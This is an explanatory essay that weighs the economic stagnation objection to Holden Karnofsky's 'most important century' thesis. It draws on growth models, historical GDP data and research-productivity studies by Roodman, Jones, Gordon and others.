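# The stagnation objection to Karnofsky's "most important century"

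## What does Karnofsky argue, and where does stagnation come in?

Holden Karnofsky set out the "most important century" hypothesis in 2021 in a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, and was then helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He later joined the AI company Anthropic. He claims that this century could matter more than any other in human history, because advanced AI could set off an explosion in economic growth and scientific progress. The stagnation objection is that growth may instead slow permanently and end at or near zero.

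Karnofsky's argument starts from a kind of AI that he names PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. PASTA is any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology, even if it can't match humans at anything else. The AI of 2021 helped with research but could not do every part of it, so, in his words, "innovation is ultimately bottlenecked by humans". PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and find cheaper ways of making more PASTA systems, so the supply of researchers would no longer depend on how many people are born.

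In a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he suggested that the explosion that follows could compress the developments one might expect over 100,000 years into ten years, or one. They might include digital people, meaning computer simulations of human minds, and settlements around other stars.

The last step in the argument concerns how long the change would last. In *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of his Cold Takes series, Karnofsky gives the thesis two parts. The first is that technology developed this century will end the period in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events. The second is that whatever takes over, perhaps digital people or AI with aims of its own, will build "highly stable civilizations" that fill the galaxy for billions of years. In his view, people alive at the transition have the last chance to influence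 how it goes, and it is very unclear whether the outcome would be good or bad.

Without the explosion, Karnofsky's argument loses most of its urgency. Humanity might still reach the stars, but there would be no particular reason to expect the decisive events in this century rather than in one of the next thousand.

### Growth rates, doubling times and productivity

Economists measure growth as the percentage by which output, adjusted for inflation, rises in a year. Growth compounds, so an economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. At 10 percent it takes a little over seven years, and at 100 percent it takes one. Growth at a constant percentage is exponential, and its doubling time stays the same. When the percentage keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is superexponential.

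The world economy usually grows faster than the richest countries do, because poorer countries can catch up by adopting existing ideas. Growth in the richest countries, or frontier growth, depends much more on new ideas. Karnofsky uses 2 percent a year as a decent guess for frontier growth.

Part of any country's economic growth comes from adding workers and machines. Economists attribute the rest to total factor productivity, or TFP. If labour and capital both grow by 1 percent and output grows by 2 percent, TFP has grown by about 1 percent. Because TFP is whatever is left over, it includes measurement errors as well as inventions, but over long periods it is a rough gauge of technical progress. This remainder is large. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the economist David Roodman (2020) notes that industrial countries got more value from a given amount of labour and capital in 1950 than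 in 1870. Ideas also spread in a way that machines don't, because any number of people can use a discovery at once, while only one farmer can use a plough at a time.

### Two charts and three futures

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky charts the world economy twice from the same historical data. The first chart begins in 1950. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and a dotted line extends it into the future, an outlook he calls "Business As Usual". The second chart begins in 5000 BC, so the first covers about 1 percent of its period. Here the line rises jaggedly and ever more steeply until it is nearly vertical, and several dotted lines fan out from its tip.

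Karnofsky argues that business as usual cannot last, because another 8,200 years of 2 percent growth would require several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. He sees three main alternatives, though he allows that something else may happen. In an explosion, the economy doubles every year, week or even hour. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ends civilisation or permanently prevents it from regaining today's growth. In stagnation, "we'll reach the economy's 'maximum size' and growth will essentially stop", and people argue over how to divide what there is.

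Karnofsky later describes stagnation more gently, as growth that "gradually slows over time" until "we eventually end up in a no-growth economy". He adds, "But I don't think that's the most likely future."

Karnofsky's wording varies. In the summary at the top of the same post he writes "growth slows or ends", while in the guide to the series he describes growth and scientific advancement as merely slowing down. An economy that settled at half a percent growth a year would be stagnant under one wording but not another. The version that is an alternative to explosive growth is the one in which growth slows permanently and ends up at or near zero.

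Karnofsky and people who expect stagnation agree that growth will stop, but they disagree about whether it will speed up first. Even explosive growth would run into physical limits. He calculates that an economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20.

Karnofsky expects growth to speed up because the long-run chart shows it accelerating, and if that acceleration continued, growth would become explosive. He is extrapolating from a trend, so his argument depends a good deal on what caused the trend.

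### The loop, and the curve that reaches infinity

His explanation, in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, is a feedback loop of "more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas". For example, a better plough produces more grain, which feeds more children, some of whom grow up to improve the plough.

Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gives an example of how quickly such a loop can run. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, each stock grows by four units in the next generation, from two to six, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold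 in the second.

To see whether real history looks like this, he fitted a simpler model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The core of it, in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is one equation:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. An endless series of such doublings takes only about three times as long as the first, so output reaches infinity on a definite date.

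The full model adds random shocks, so plagues and lucky inventions can change the date of the explosion. The median year is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side, and the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69.

Nobody, including Roodman, expects infinite output in 2047. Karnofsky takes the infinity to mean that "We'll see the fastest growth possible before we hit the limits." Roodman is more guarded. In the mathematics, innovation is a stream of infinitely small steps that spread round the world instantly. Real inventions take time to catch on, and any such delay keeps output finite, though it can still become enormous. When he adds natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated boom turns into a crash. He concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run, with AI the most plausible route to an explosion. This is evidence against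 business as usual, but much weaker evidence about which alternative will follow. Roodman thinks it is hard to know whether the recent slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an earlier curve of this sort to world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though they were evidently joking about the day. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and had fallen by half by 2020, when Roodman wrote.

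The loop broke at the link from output to people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson (2021), dates the break to about 1880, when birth rates began to fall even as people grew richer. Extra output no longer automatically brought extra people, and hence extra ideas. The fitted curve doesn't reflect this change, and puts growth in 2020 at 7 percent, while recent rates were about 2 percent in the leading economies and 3.5 percent worldwide. Roodman's model has a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30 percent growth. When Davidson forced the model to start from 3.5 percent growth, that date moved to about 2075, and when he forced it to start from 2 percent, the date moved to 2110 or later.

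PASTA would restore the link between output and the number of researchers, since output could then pay for more AI researchers instead of feeding more human ones. The growth models give this idea some support, because they typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for workers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* But as Davidson stresses, a curve fitted to ten thousand years of human population and farming can't be used to predict when such machines will arrive. Any forecast of when explosive growth will start has to come from evidence about AI.

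### Does the history fit the curve?

All this assumes that the early data are reliable enough to fit. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined several datasets on premodern growth and found "very little empirical support" for the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming to the 20th century. Many of the numbers are close to guesswork. For example, the population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer trace back, as far as Garfinkel could tell, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

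Garfinkel also ran a regression on population up to 1700, using an equation of the same form as Roodman's. The estimated exponent had a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, where zero means plain exponential growth. The result therefore doesn't rule out exponential growth, but most of the interval lies above zero, and any value above zero makes the equation eventually reach infinity. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

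Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He was inclined to accept that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that dropping them removed only one data point from the case for acceleration. Growth since 1500, where the records are better, has in his view clearly accelerated. He also thought that continuous acceleration with some noise was a simpler hypothesis than a set of separate jumps. Garfinkel replied that foraging, farming and industrial economies differ so much that it would be surprising if one equation covered them all. They did not settle the question. Christiano described his own conclusion from the historical record as "maybe, maybe not", and accepted that decades of slower growth should raise the odds of stagnation.

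Suppose that history did move in jumps. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, had already asked what that would imply. He fits world output with three modes of steady exponential growth:

| Mode | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before it (for hunting, that was the growth of animal brains). If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double in 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

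Hanson makes his forecast conditional on a faster growth mode being possible and on the next transition resembling the earlier ones, of which there are very few. Growth in the industrial mode has also not sped up as his model implies. When he wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years, which he interpreted as the middle of a slow transition towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. But in Roodman's data, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

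Karnofsky's best guess is that continuous acceleration is a reasonable, if ambiguous, fit to the past. If better data ruled it out, he would fall back on Hanson, who also projects a dramatic speed-up within about a century, and on the growth models, which imply that full automation would cause an explosion regardless of how growth behaved in the distant past. He concedes that "the arguments would be some amount weaker". That seems about right for the claim that AI could cause an explosion. His dismissal of stagnation would be weakened more, because it rested on the chart. If growth jumped once, two centuries ago, the chart gives little reason to expect another jump before a slowdown.

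### Three claims that share a name

People who answer Karnofsky by predicting stagnation can mean quite different things, and they part company with him at different points.

Some people expect economic growth to fade because they think advanced AI will never arrive. Ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more researchers. Davidson notes that the standard models therefore imply growth will gradually slow once world population levels off. Karnofsky disputes the premise about AI, though with considerable uncertainty. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

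Other critics accept that advanced AI will arrive but deny that it will cause explosive growth. On this view, AI systems take over much of research and office work, but the jobs they can't do or can't speed up hold back everything else. Clinical trials and the building of power stations are likely examples. Karnofsky lists the question of how complete automation has to be among the weak points of his series. Better AI does not by itself refute this version of the objection, because growth is still limited by whatever tasks AI can't do or speed up.

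Another forecast is that growth stays near 2 percent for the rest of this century and fades later. Roodman treats something close to this as the reasonable conventional view, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth converges to 2.5 percent a year or less. The economist Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. This would explain the later fade, because growth rates would drift towards zero even as living standards kept rising. Someone who holds this view can agree with Karnofsky that business as usual must end but see no reason for it to end by 2100.

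In research for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI will drive explosive growth this century. He also estimated at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing about 1.4 percent a year. Growth could be that slow without advanced AI, or with widespread advanced AI if bottlenecks still limited growth.

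## If growth slows down, is this century still unusual?

Karnofsky thinks this century is remarkable even if explosive growth never comes. He argues, using a calculation about atoms, that growth at today's rate can only last for a short part of history, so anyone who lives through it lives at an unusual time.

### Why 2 percent growth has to stop

At 2 percent annual growth, output in 8,200 years would be 1.02^8,200 times today's, or about 3 × 10^70. Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the Milky Way by dividing a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times the Sun's, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. This gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, which is an overestimate because hydrogen is the lightest element. Even with that many atoms, each would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

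He makes other generous assumptions too. Travellers who left now at the speed of light would reach only a small part of the galaxy in 8,200 years. At 3 percent growth, which is closer to the world economy's recent rate, the economy would reach the limit after about 5,500 years. He also cites a similar calculation for energy use, in which growth of 2.3 percent a year would have humanity needing the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

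The details hardly matter, because an economy grows 10^70-fold in only about 233 doublings, whether those take 8,200 years or, if growth explodes, a couple of centuries or less. A galaxy a thousand times larger would allow only ten more doublings.

The economy can grow as fast as it does this century for at most about 82 future centuries (8,200 years), unless it shrinks in other centuries and makes room for more growth. The 20th is the only past century with comparable growth. Karnofsky therefore thinks this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. If growth slows early, fewer later centuries will match this one, so on this measure stagnation makes our century more unusual.

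### Does growth need atoms?

Some readers objected that growth doesn't have to use more matter. For example, a good song needs no more atoms than a bad one. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that value could keep growing this way and asks what that would involve.

Suppose people valued some new experience at 10^85 of today's dollars. The world produces a little less than 10^14 dollars a year, so giving this experience to one person, whose body has only about 10^28 atoms, would add about 10^71 times today's annual output. The economy would then have passed Karnofsky's limit. But suppose someone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about a gamble's average outcome, and values their own life at about a year of world output. They should accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If there were one such person for every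 atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, they would probably all die.

He also imagines that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that a "perfect year" consisted entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would still match their total value in 9,150 years. Karnofsky puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better than perfect to match the economy's output.

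Karnofsky says that his point about atoms was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". In discussion with readers he agreed that it is an intuition pump, a thought experiment that prompts a judgement without establishing it. He also doubts that the economy would reach the limits through steady 2 percent growth. If people learned how to arrange matter into something so valuable, he expects they would do it quickly and then run into the limits.

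The gamble is the weakest part of his reply. It works only if happiness rises in proportion to economic output, and people should risk death in proportion to the happiness on offer. Output per person in America is more than twice that in Greece, but few Greeks would accept a 50% chance of death to move there. American output per person is also roughly 50 times that of the Roman Empire, but an American would be unwise to accept a 50 in 51 chance of death to avoid exile to ancient Rome.

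Karnofsky calls the assumption about risk "iffy", and he specifies that he means growth in whatever is truly valuable about output. Defining growth this way makes his argument easier to defend, but the argument then applies less directly to measured output. Statisticians measure long-run growth by linking many small comparisons between neighbouring years, so measured output could grow 10^71-fold without anyone valuing the end point 10^71 times as much as the start. His examples make it hard to believe that life could keep getting 2 percent better every year for 10,000 years, but they are weaker evidence against GDP growing at that rate for that long.

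The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold, provides another way to estimate the limit. For the Milky Way, the bound is about 4 × 10^106 bits. An economy that began with one bit and grew 2 percent a year would reach it in about 12,400 years. Value might grow faster than information, so this isn't a proof either. But if the two grow together, counting bits instead of atoms extends the limit by only a few thousand years.

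### The simmer scenario

Growth could also fall well below 2 percent a year without stopping. In the simmer scenario, proposed as a fourth future alongside explosion, stagnation and collapse, growth slows to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year and stays there for 25,000 years. Light takes about that long to reach the nearest neighbouring galaxy, where people could find more matter to use.

If the economy can grow by a factor of N in that time, the highest steady growth rate is ln(N) / 25,000, where ln is the natural logarithm. N depends on how much matter it takes to support an economy the size of today's. With 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, the results are:

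| Matter needed for one of today's world economies | N | Highest steady growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| One atom | 10^70 | 0.64% a year |
| The atoms in one human body (10^28) | 10^42 | 0.39% a year |
| The atoms in all living people (10^38) | 10^32 | 0.29% a year |
| The atoms in the whole Earth (10^50) | 10^20 | 0.18% a year |

The original version of the scenario gives lower rates for the same cases: 0.5, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.06 percent. Those rates imply about 10^57 atoms, roughly the number in the Sun. Correcting them helps the scenario. Even in the last row, where people never learn to use matter more productively than the Earth does now, growth could continue at nearly 0.2 percent.

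Such a future would make lock-in, the permanent fixing of a civilisation's values or institutions, less likely. At 0.2 percent growth, the economy doubles about every 350 years. If 2 percent growth brings an invention as important as the computer every 50 years, which is only a guess, then 0.2 percent would bring one every 500 years, or about 50 over the whole period. The printing press contributed to wars, revolutions and new religious movements. A civilisation that had a comparable upheaval every few centuries would have trouble keeping its values fixed, and no single century would settle its future.

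This is less convincing if rulers have tools for preventing change. In the Cold Takes series, Karnofsky imagines simulated societies that reset automatically whenever a particular religion, for example, loses its dominance. One defence of the simmer scenario is that AI powerful enough to lock in the future could also raise growth, and the world would then be in an explosion. But a government that valued stability might have such AI and choose not to use it for growth.

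Simmering is best understood as a mild and extremely slow form of stagnation rather than a fourth future. Growth of 0.2 percent a year is fast by historical standards. In Hanson's figures, the farming economy took 909 years to double. But once settlers leave the galaxy, the speed of light limits how fast they can reach new matter. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so if output grows in proportion to that volume, the annual growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since they set out. After 25,000 years that is 0.012 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

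A slowdown would still be awkward for Karnofsky's argument. The 21st century would be among the few fastest-growing centuries in history, but it might have little influence on the long-run future.

### From "fast-growing" to "most important"

Karnofsky introduces the calculation as a step towards showing that we live in "a remarkable century, not just a remarkable era", but it supports the claim about the era much better. A limit 82 centuries away is compatible with growth slowing in 2050, 5050 or 9050. If you knew only that the decisive century was one of those 82, you would give this one a little over a 1 percent chance. That is far more than the 1 in 10 million you would get by picking a century at random from a civilisation that lasts a billion years, but still far too low to be a good reason to think the decisive century is ours.

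Important events might cluster in periods of fast growth. Karnofsky points to *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which starts in 4 million BC but covers the years after 1500 in 553 of its 654 pages. He acknowledges that such books may favour the recent past. If discoveries come from research effort, a century with far more researchers than any before it has a better than average chance of producing a decisive discovery, though the next century would too if growth continued.

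Some readers reacted to the calculation with, roughly, "Call me in a few thousand years". In Cold Takes, Karnofsky answers that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would. He considers someone who expects progress to stagnate and civilisations to rise and fall, so that spreading across the galaxy takes another 100,000 years. On his timeline of the galaxy's history, the gap between that view and his own is less than a pixel wide. He admits that the slower view lacks the same urgency for our generation. This is a large concession because his thesis is about this century in particular, which is only one of the thousand in that period.

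Karnofsky's definition of "most important" does not depend on growth rates. The century could qualify through either part of his thesis, the handover from humans as we know them or the founding of stable civilisations across the galaxy. If something like PASTA is developed this century, he gives the first at least a 50 percent chance and the second at least 25 percent. Multiplying these by his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives at least about one in three for the first and one in six for the second. Elsewhere he puts the chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" at 15 to 30 percent, slightly lower than those figures.

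One critique of the series is that its claims shift. Karnofsky offers no general measure for comparing the importance of two centuries, and his definitions mix what "most important" means with reasons for thinking this century qualifies. He also says he chose the phrase "most important century" largely as "a wake-up call", and would still think the general idea "importantly right" if the title turned out to be wrong.

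The critique is fair about growth. Karnofsky uses our unusual growth rate to make readers more open to strange possibilities, but he doesn't show how much it raises the odds of transformative AI, and the growth calculation can't replace his argument about AI if that argument fails. The critique is weaker against the AI argument itself, where he names a development, a date and a probability that others can dispute.

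### Would stagnation itself be momentous?

In the end notes to *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) follows Karnofsky's reasoning about growth and thinks there is a very strong case that we live at an enormously influential time. But he had argued elsewhere against the idea that it is the most influential time ever. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave two reasons for his earlier doubts. We could have lived at any time, so it would be very unlikely for us to find ourselves at the crucial one, and the pace of progress had been stable for a century. He has since come to think that the next few years may be critical because of AI.

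In the book's notes, MacAskill gives a 35 percent chance that growth this century slows and tends towards stagnation, and a 30 percent chance that it becomes faster than exponential. He thinks a long stagnation would be dangerous. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* recounts his comparison of civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff, who tires if he stops. People already have some dangerous technologies, and engineered pathogens are among his main worries. Without further progress, people would live with these threats for longer and without better defences. MacAskill says this would add to the total risk without removing any later danger, because people would still face the dangers of new technologies once growth resumed.

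How much stagnation matters depends on how long it lasts. MacAskill considers a 90 percent chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts 10,000 years, for an average of more than 1,000 years. He puts the risk that civilisation ends this century, leaving aside an AI takeover, at between 0.1 and 1 percent. If that risk were the same every century, stagnation would add roughly a 1 to 8 percent chance of the end of civilisation. Most of this added risk comes from the small chance of a very long stagnation. If that chance were 2 percent instead of 10, the added risk would be about 0.4 to 3 percent.

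Those large stakes could make it very valuable to prevent stagnation, but they don't make this the century that decides everything. MacAskill expects no permanent lock-in during a stagnation, because he thinks lock-in would require artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), and a world with it wouldn't be stagnating. Cultures would keep changing over thousands of years until one of them restarted growth, and that culture would probably make the decisive choices.

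## Why do economists expect growth to slow?

The main argument for a slowdown starts from the fact that rich countries have kept growing at about 2 percent a year only by putting many times more people and money into research. If research effort can't keep rising that fast, growth should fall, and some economists think it already has.

### More researchers for the same growth

To find out how much research growth takes, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split it into two parts:

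growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. In most of its cases, that number is research spending divided by the average pay of university-educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. New laboratory equipment therefore counts as research effort, and a less able researcher on lower pay counts for less than a top researcher on higher pay.

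Their best-known case is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a computer chip to double about every two years. The 2017 working-paper version covers the relevant research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers worldwide from 1971 to 2014. The pace of doubling barely changed over those years, but each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. The factor is 8 on their narrowest count of the spending and 26 on a broad one.

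They find much the same elsewhere. Research productivity for crop yields fell about 5 percent a year. For cancer, they measure research by publications instead of spending. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006. This number had risen in the decade before 1985, so ideas can also get easier to find for a while. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

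The single-product cases matter because the national figures alone could mislead. If the economy keeps adding new kinds of product, researchers spread out over more of them, and research on each one might be as productive as ever.

Bloom and colleagues define an "idea" as a fixed percentage improvement. By this measure, a plant breeder who adds the same number of bushels to the harvest every year becomes less productive as the harvest grows. They concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their results don't show that scientists discover less than they used to, but their measure is the right one for the stagnation objection, which is about percentage growth.

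### The idea equation

Economists explain these findings with semi-endogenous growth models. Growth in these models comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the models usually take as given. The core is one equation:

new ideas per year = R^λ × Q^φ

R is research effort and Q is the stock of existing ideas. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means they help, as when a better microscope speeds up biology. A negative φ means they make new ones harder to find, because people have already made the easy discoveries.

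Earlier models assumed that φ was exactly 1, which means a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth forever. Jones finds in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that American data fit a φ of about −2 if λ is 1. Jones also worked on the Bloom study and is one of the main developers of these models.

Dividing both sides of the equation by Q gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, that rate is proportional to R / Q³. Suppose the stock is growing at 1 percent a year today and research effort never changes. After a century the stock is 59 percent larger. Since 1.59 cubed is about 4, growth has fallen to a quarter of its old rate, or 0.25 percent a year.

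For growth to hold steady, R has to rise as fast as Q³, which means three times as fast as Q itself. If effort grows by 1 percent a year, idea growth therefore settles at a third of a percent. Here are four cases, all starting from 1 percent:

| Research effort | Idea growth after 100 years | Eventual idea growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 1% | 1% |
| Grows 1% a year | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Stays constant | 0.25% | Falls towards zero |
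| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.13% | Falls towards zero |

In the first row, society needs about 20 times as much research effort after a century just to keep growth where it was.

Long-run idea growth equals the growth of research effort multiplied by λ / (1 − φ). The value of λ is uncertain, but this ratio is not very sensitive to it. If λ is a half, the same historical data imply a less extreme φ, and the ratio is still roughly a third.

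The difficulty also varies widely between fields. Jones puts 1 − φ at about 3 for the whole economy, 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and only 0.2 for computer chips. Moore's law is therefore a mild example, though it is the one most often quoted. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, a large gain for an 18-fold increase in research.

### Growth from sources that run out

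Growth in living standards has stayed near 2 percent even though ideas have long been getting harder to find. Jones explains this by breaking down American growth since the 1950s into its sources. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points a year, and a larger share of the population in paid work, mostly because more women took jobs, contributed 0.2. Another 0.3 came from better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. The largest part, about 0.7 points, came from a rising share of people doing research. Population growth contributed the remaining 0.3 points.

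Every source of growth on this list except population growth has a limit. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s had almost 14, but schooling can't keep rising forever, and the figure has already levelled off. Once the other sources are exhausted, only the 0.3 percent from population growth remains. At that rate living standards would double about every 230 years instead of every 35, which would be close to the simmer scenario.

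Jones describes the breakdown as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that a 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises incomes by a third of a percent. If the true figure were half a percent, long-run growth would be 0.5 percent. The calculation would still imply slower growth, because no plausible figure produces 2 percent growth when the population grows at 1 percent.

The timing of the slowdown is much less clear. When Jones wrote, fewer than 10 million of the world's roughly 7 billion people were full-time researchers. If the population stayed constant and research effort grew by 3 percent a year, researchers would take about 120 years to reach 5 percent of the population. Many more people could become researchers, since China and India are educating many who would once have had no chance of a scientific career, and women were still less than 12 percent of American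 inventors in 2016. Jones thinks a three- to sevenfold increase in the world's researchers could add 0.2 to 0.4 points to annual growth for a century. His model therefore gives a strong reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but a weaker reason to expect it to be near zero by 2100.

Growth in research effort already shows signs of slowing. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but Jones doubts that all Chinese research should count, since some of it helps China catch up and doesn't produce ideas new to the world.

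A falling population would be worse. In the last row of the table, where research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas never rises more than 59 percent above today's level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, in which "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes". This is stagnation in the strict sense, and the birth rates that rich countries already have would lead to it. Without migration, a population shrinks in the long run if women have fewer than about 2.1 children each, and in 2015–2020 the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and 2.5 worldwide.

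### Was fast growth a one-time event?

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, reaches a similar forecast by looking at particular inventions. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he argues that the great improvements of the past 250 years could mostly happen only once. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Running water ended that work, a gain that can't be repeated. Travel speeds rose from those of horses and sailing ships to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners have not become faster since.

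Robert Gordon attributes most of the fast growth of the 20th century to electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing, all of which came into use within about 30 years of 1870. Their effects took a century to spread through the economy. Computers and the internet, by contrast, raised productivity growth only from about 1996 to 2004. Gordon also lists six "headwinds", including an ageing population, stalled education and government debt, that would slow American growth even if innovation continued at its recent pace.

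The slowdown is plain in his later figures. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, compares years with similar unemployment, so that booms and recessions don't distort the trend:

| United States | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour worked | 2.8% | 1.75% | 1.0% |
| Growth of output per person | 2.5% | 1.75% | 0.35% |

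The last column is limited evidence that stagnation has already begun, because it covers only ten years and much of the drop in output per person has little to do with ideas. Baby boomers were retiring, so people worked fewer hours on average. Gordon's most dramatic forecast, growth of 0.2 percent a year by 2100, is also weaker evidence than it sounds. He drew a smooth curve that rises from the growth rate of medieval England and returns to it, and he calls the result a "fantasy".

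The economist Tyler Cowen agrees that the easy gains are gone but expects the slowdown to end. The subtitle of his book *The Great Stagnation*, as quoted in Jason Crawford's *Draft for comment*, says that America "got sick, and will (eventually) feel better". The idea equation allows for this if φ can change. In his slides *How I Work and Other Random Points* (2023), Jones sketches several futures for the production of ideas. In one, people run out of ideas. In another, ideas arrive in waves, each set off by a technology with as many uses as electricity. We can't tell from a century of data whether we are close to running out of ideas or between two waves.

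In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding uses Gordon's and Cowen's work to argue directly against an explosion. He points out that long-range economic forecasts generally predict declining growth, and that many technologies are close to physical limits. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90 percent of their energy into motion, so they can't become ten times as efficient. He adds that growth since 1980 has fallen further and further below Roodman's curve.

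Vinding also sees a real possibility that the fastest growth in history is behind us. By his figures, the world economy grew about 6 percent a year in 1965. It has since doubled three times, and growth has fallen to about 3 percent. Earlier in history, three doublings of the economy brought faster growth. He doesn't rule out a new acceleration.

His evidence about computing has not held up. Writing in about 2021, he expected Moore's law to end within a few years and thought the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had stopped growing after 2018. But it kept growing very quickly, because developers bought far more chips as well as better ones. So slower progress in chips did not stop progress in AI, though the rising spending fits Bloom's view that each step forward takes more and more effort.

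### Do harder ideas have to mean slower growth?

Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress, which studies and promotes technological progress, thinks many readers have misunderstood the Bloom study. Crawford argues that ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them because they have more researchers, more money and better tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes. Growth depends on the balance between these two trends. Moore's law, for example, continued even though ideas were getting harder to find. If that difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, because they had all the easy discoveries left to make.

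Crawford is right about the logic, and Jones's model includes the same balance. There were very few people in prehistory, so it predicts slow progress then too. But the model's estimate of φ already reflects some of the remedy Crawford offers, because it comes from a period in which researchers acquired computers and the internet. The estimate is about −2 even with their help, so new tools would have to improve research by more than those did.

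Crawford had become more confident by 2023, when he wrote *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*. He calls the recent slowdown a historical aberration, since growth has sped up over the long run, and sees no reason for this trend to change in the foreseeable future. Falling birth rates seem to be such a reason, because the long acceleration depended on more output leading to more people, which no longer happens. Crawford's earlier essay had acknowledged that population would eventually limit the number of researchers.

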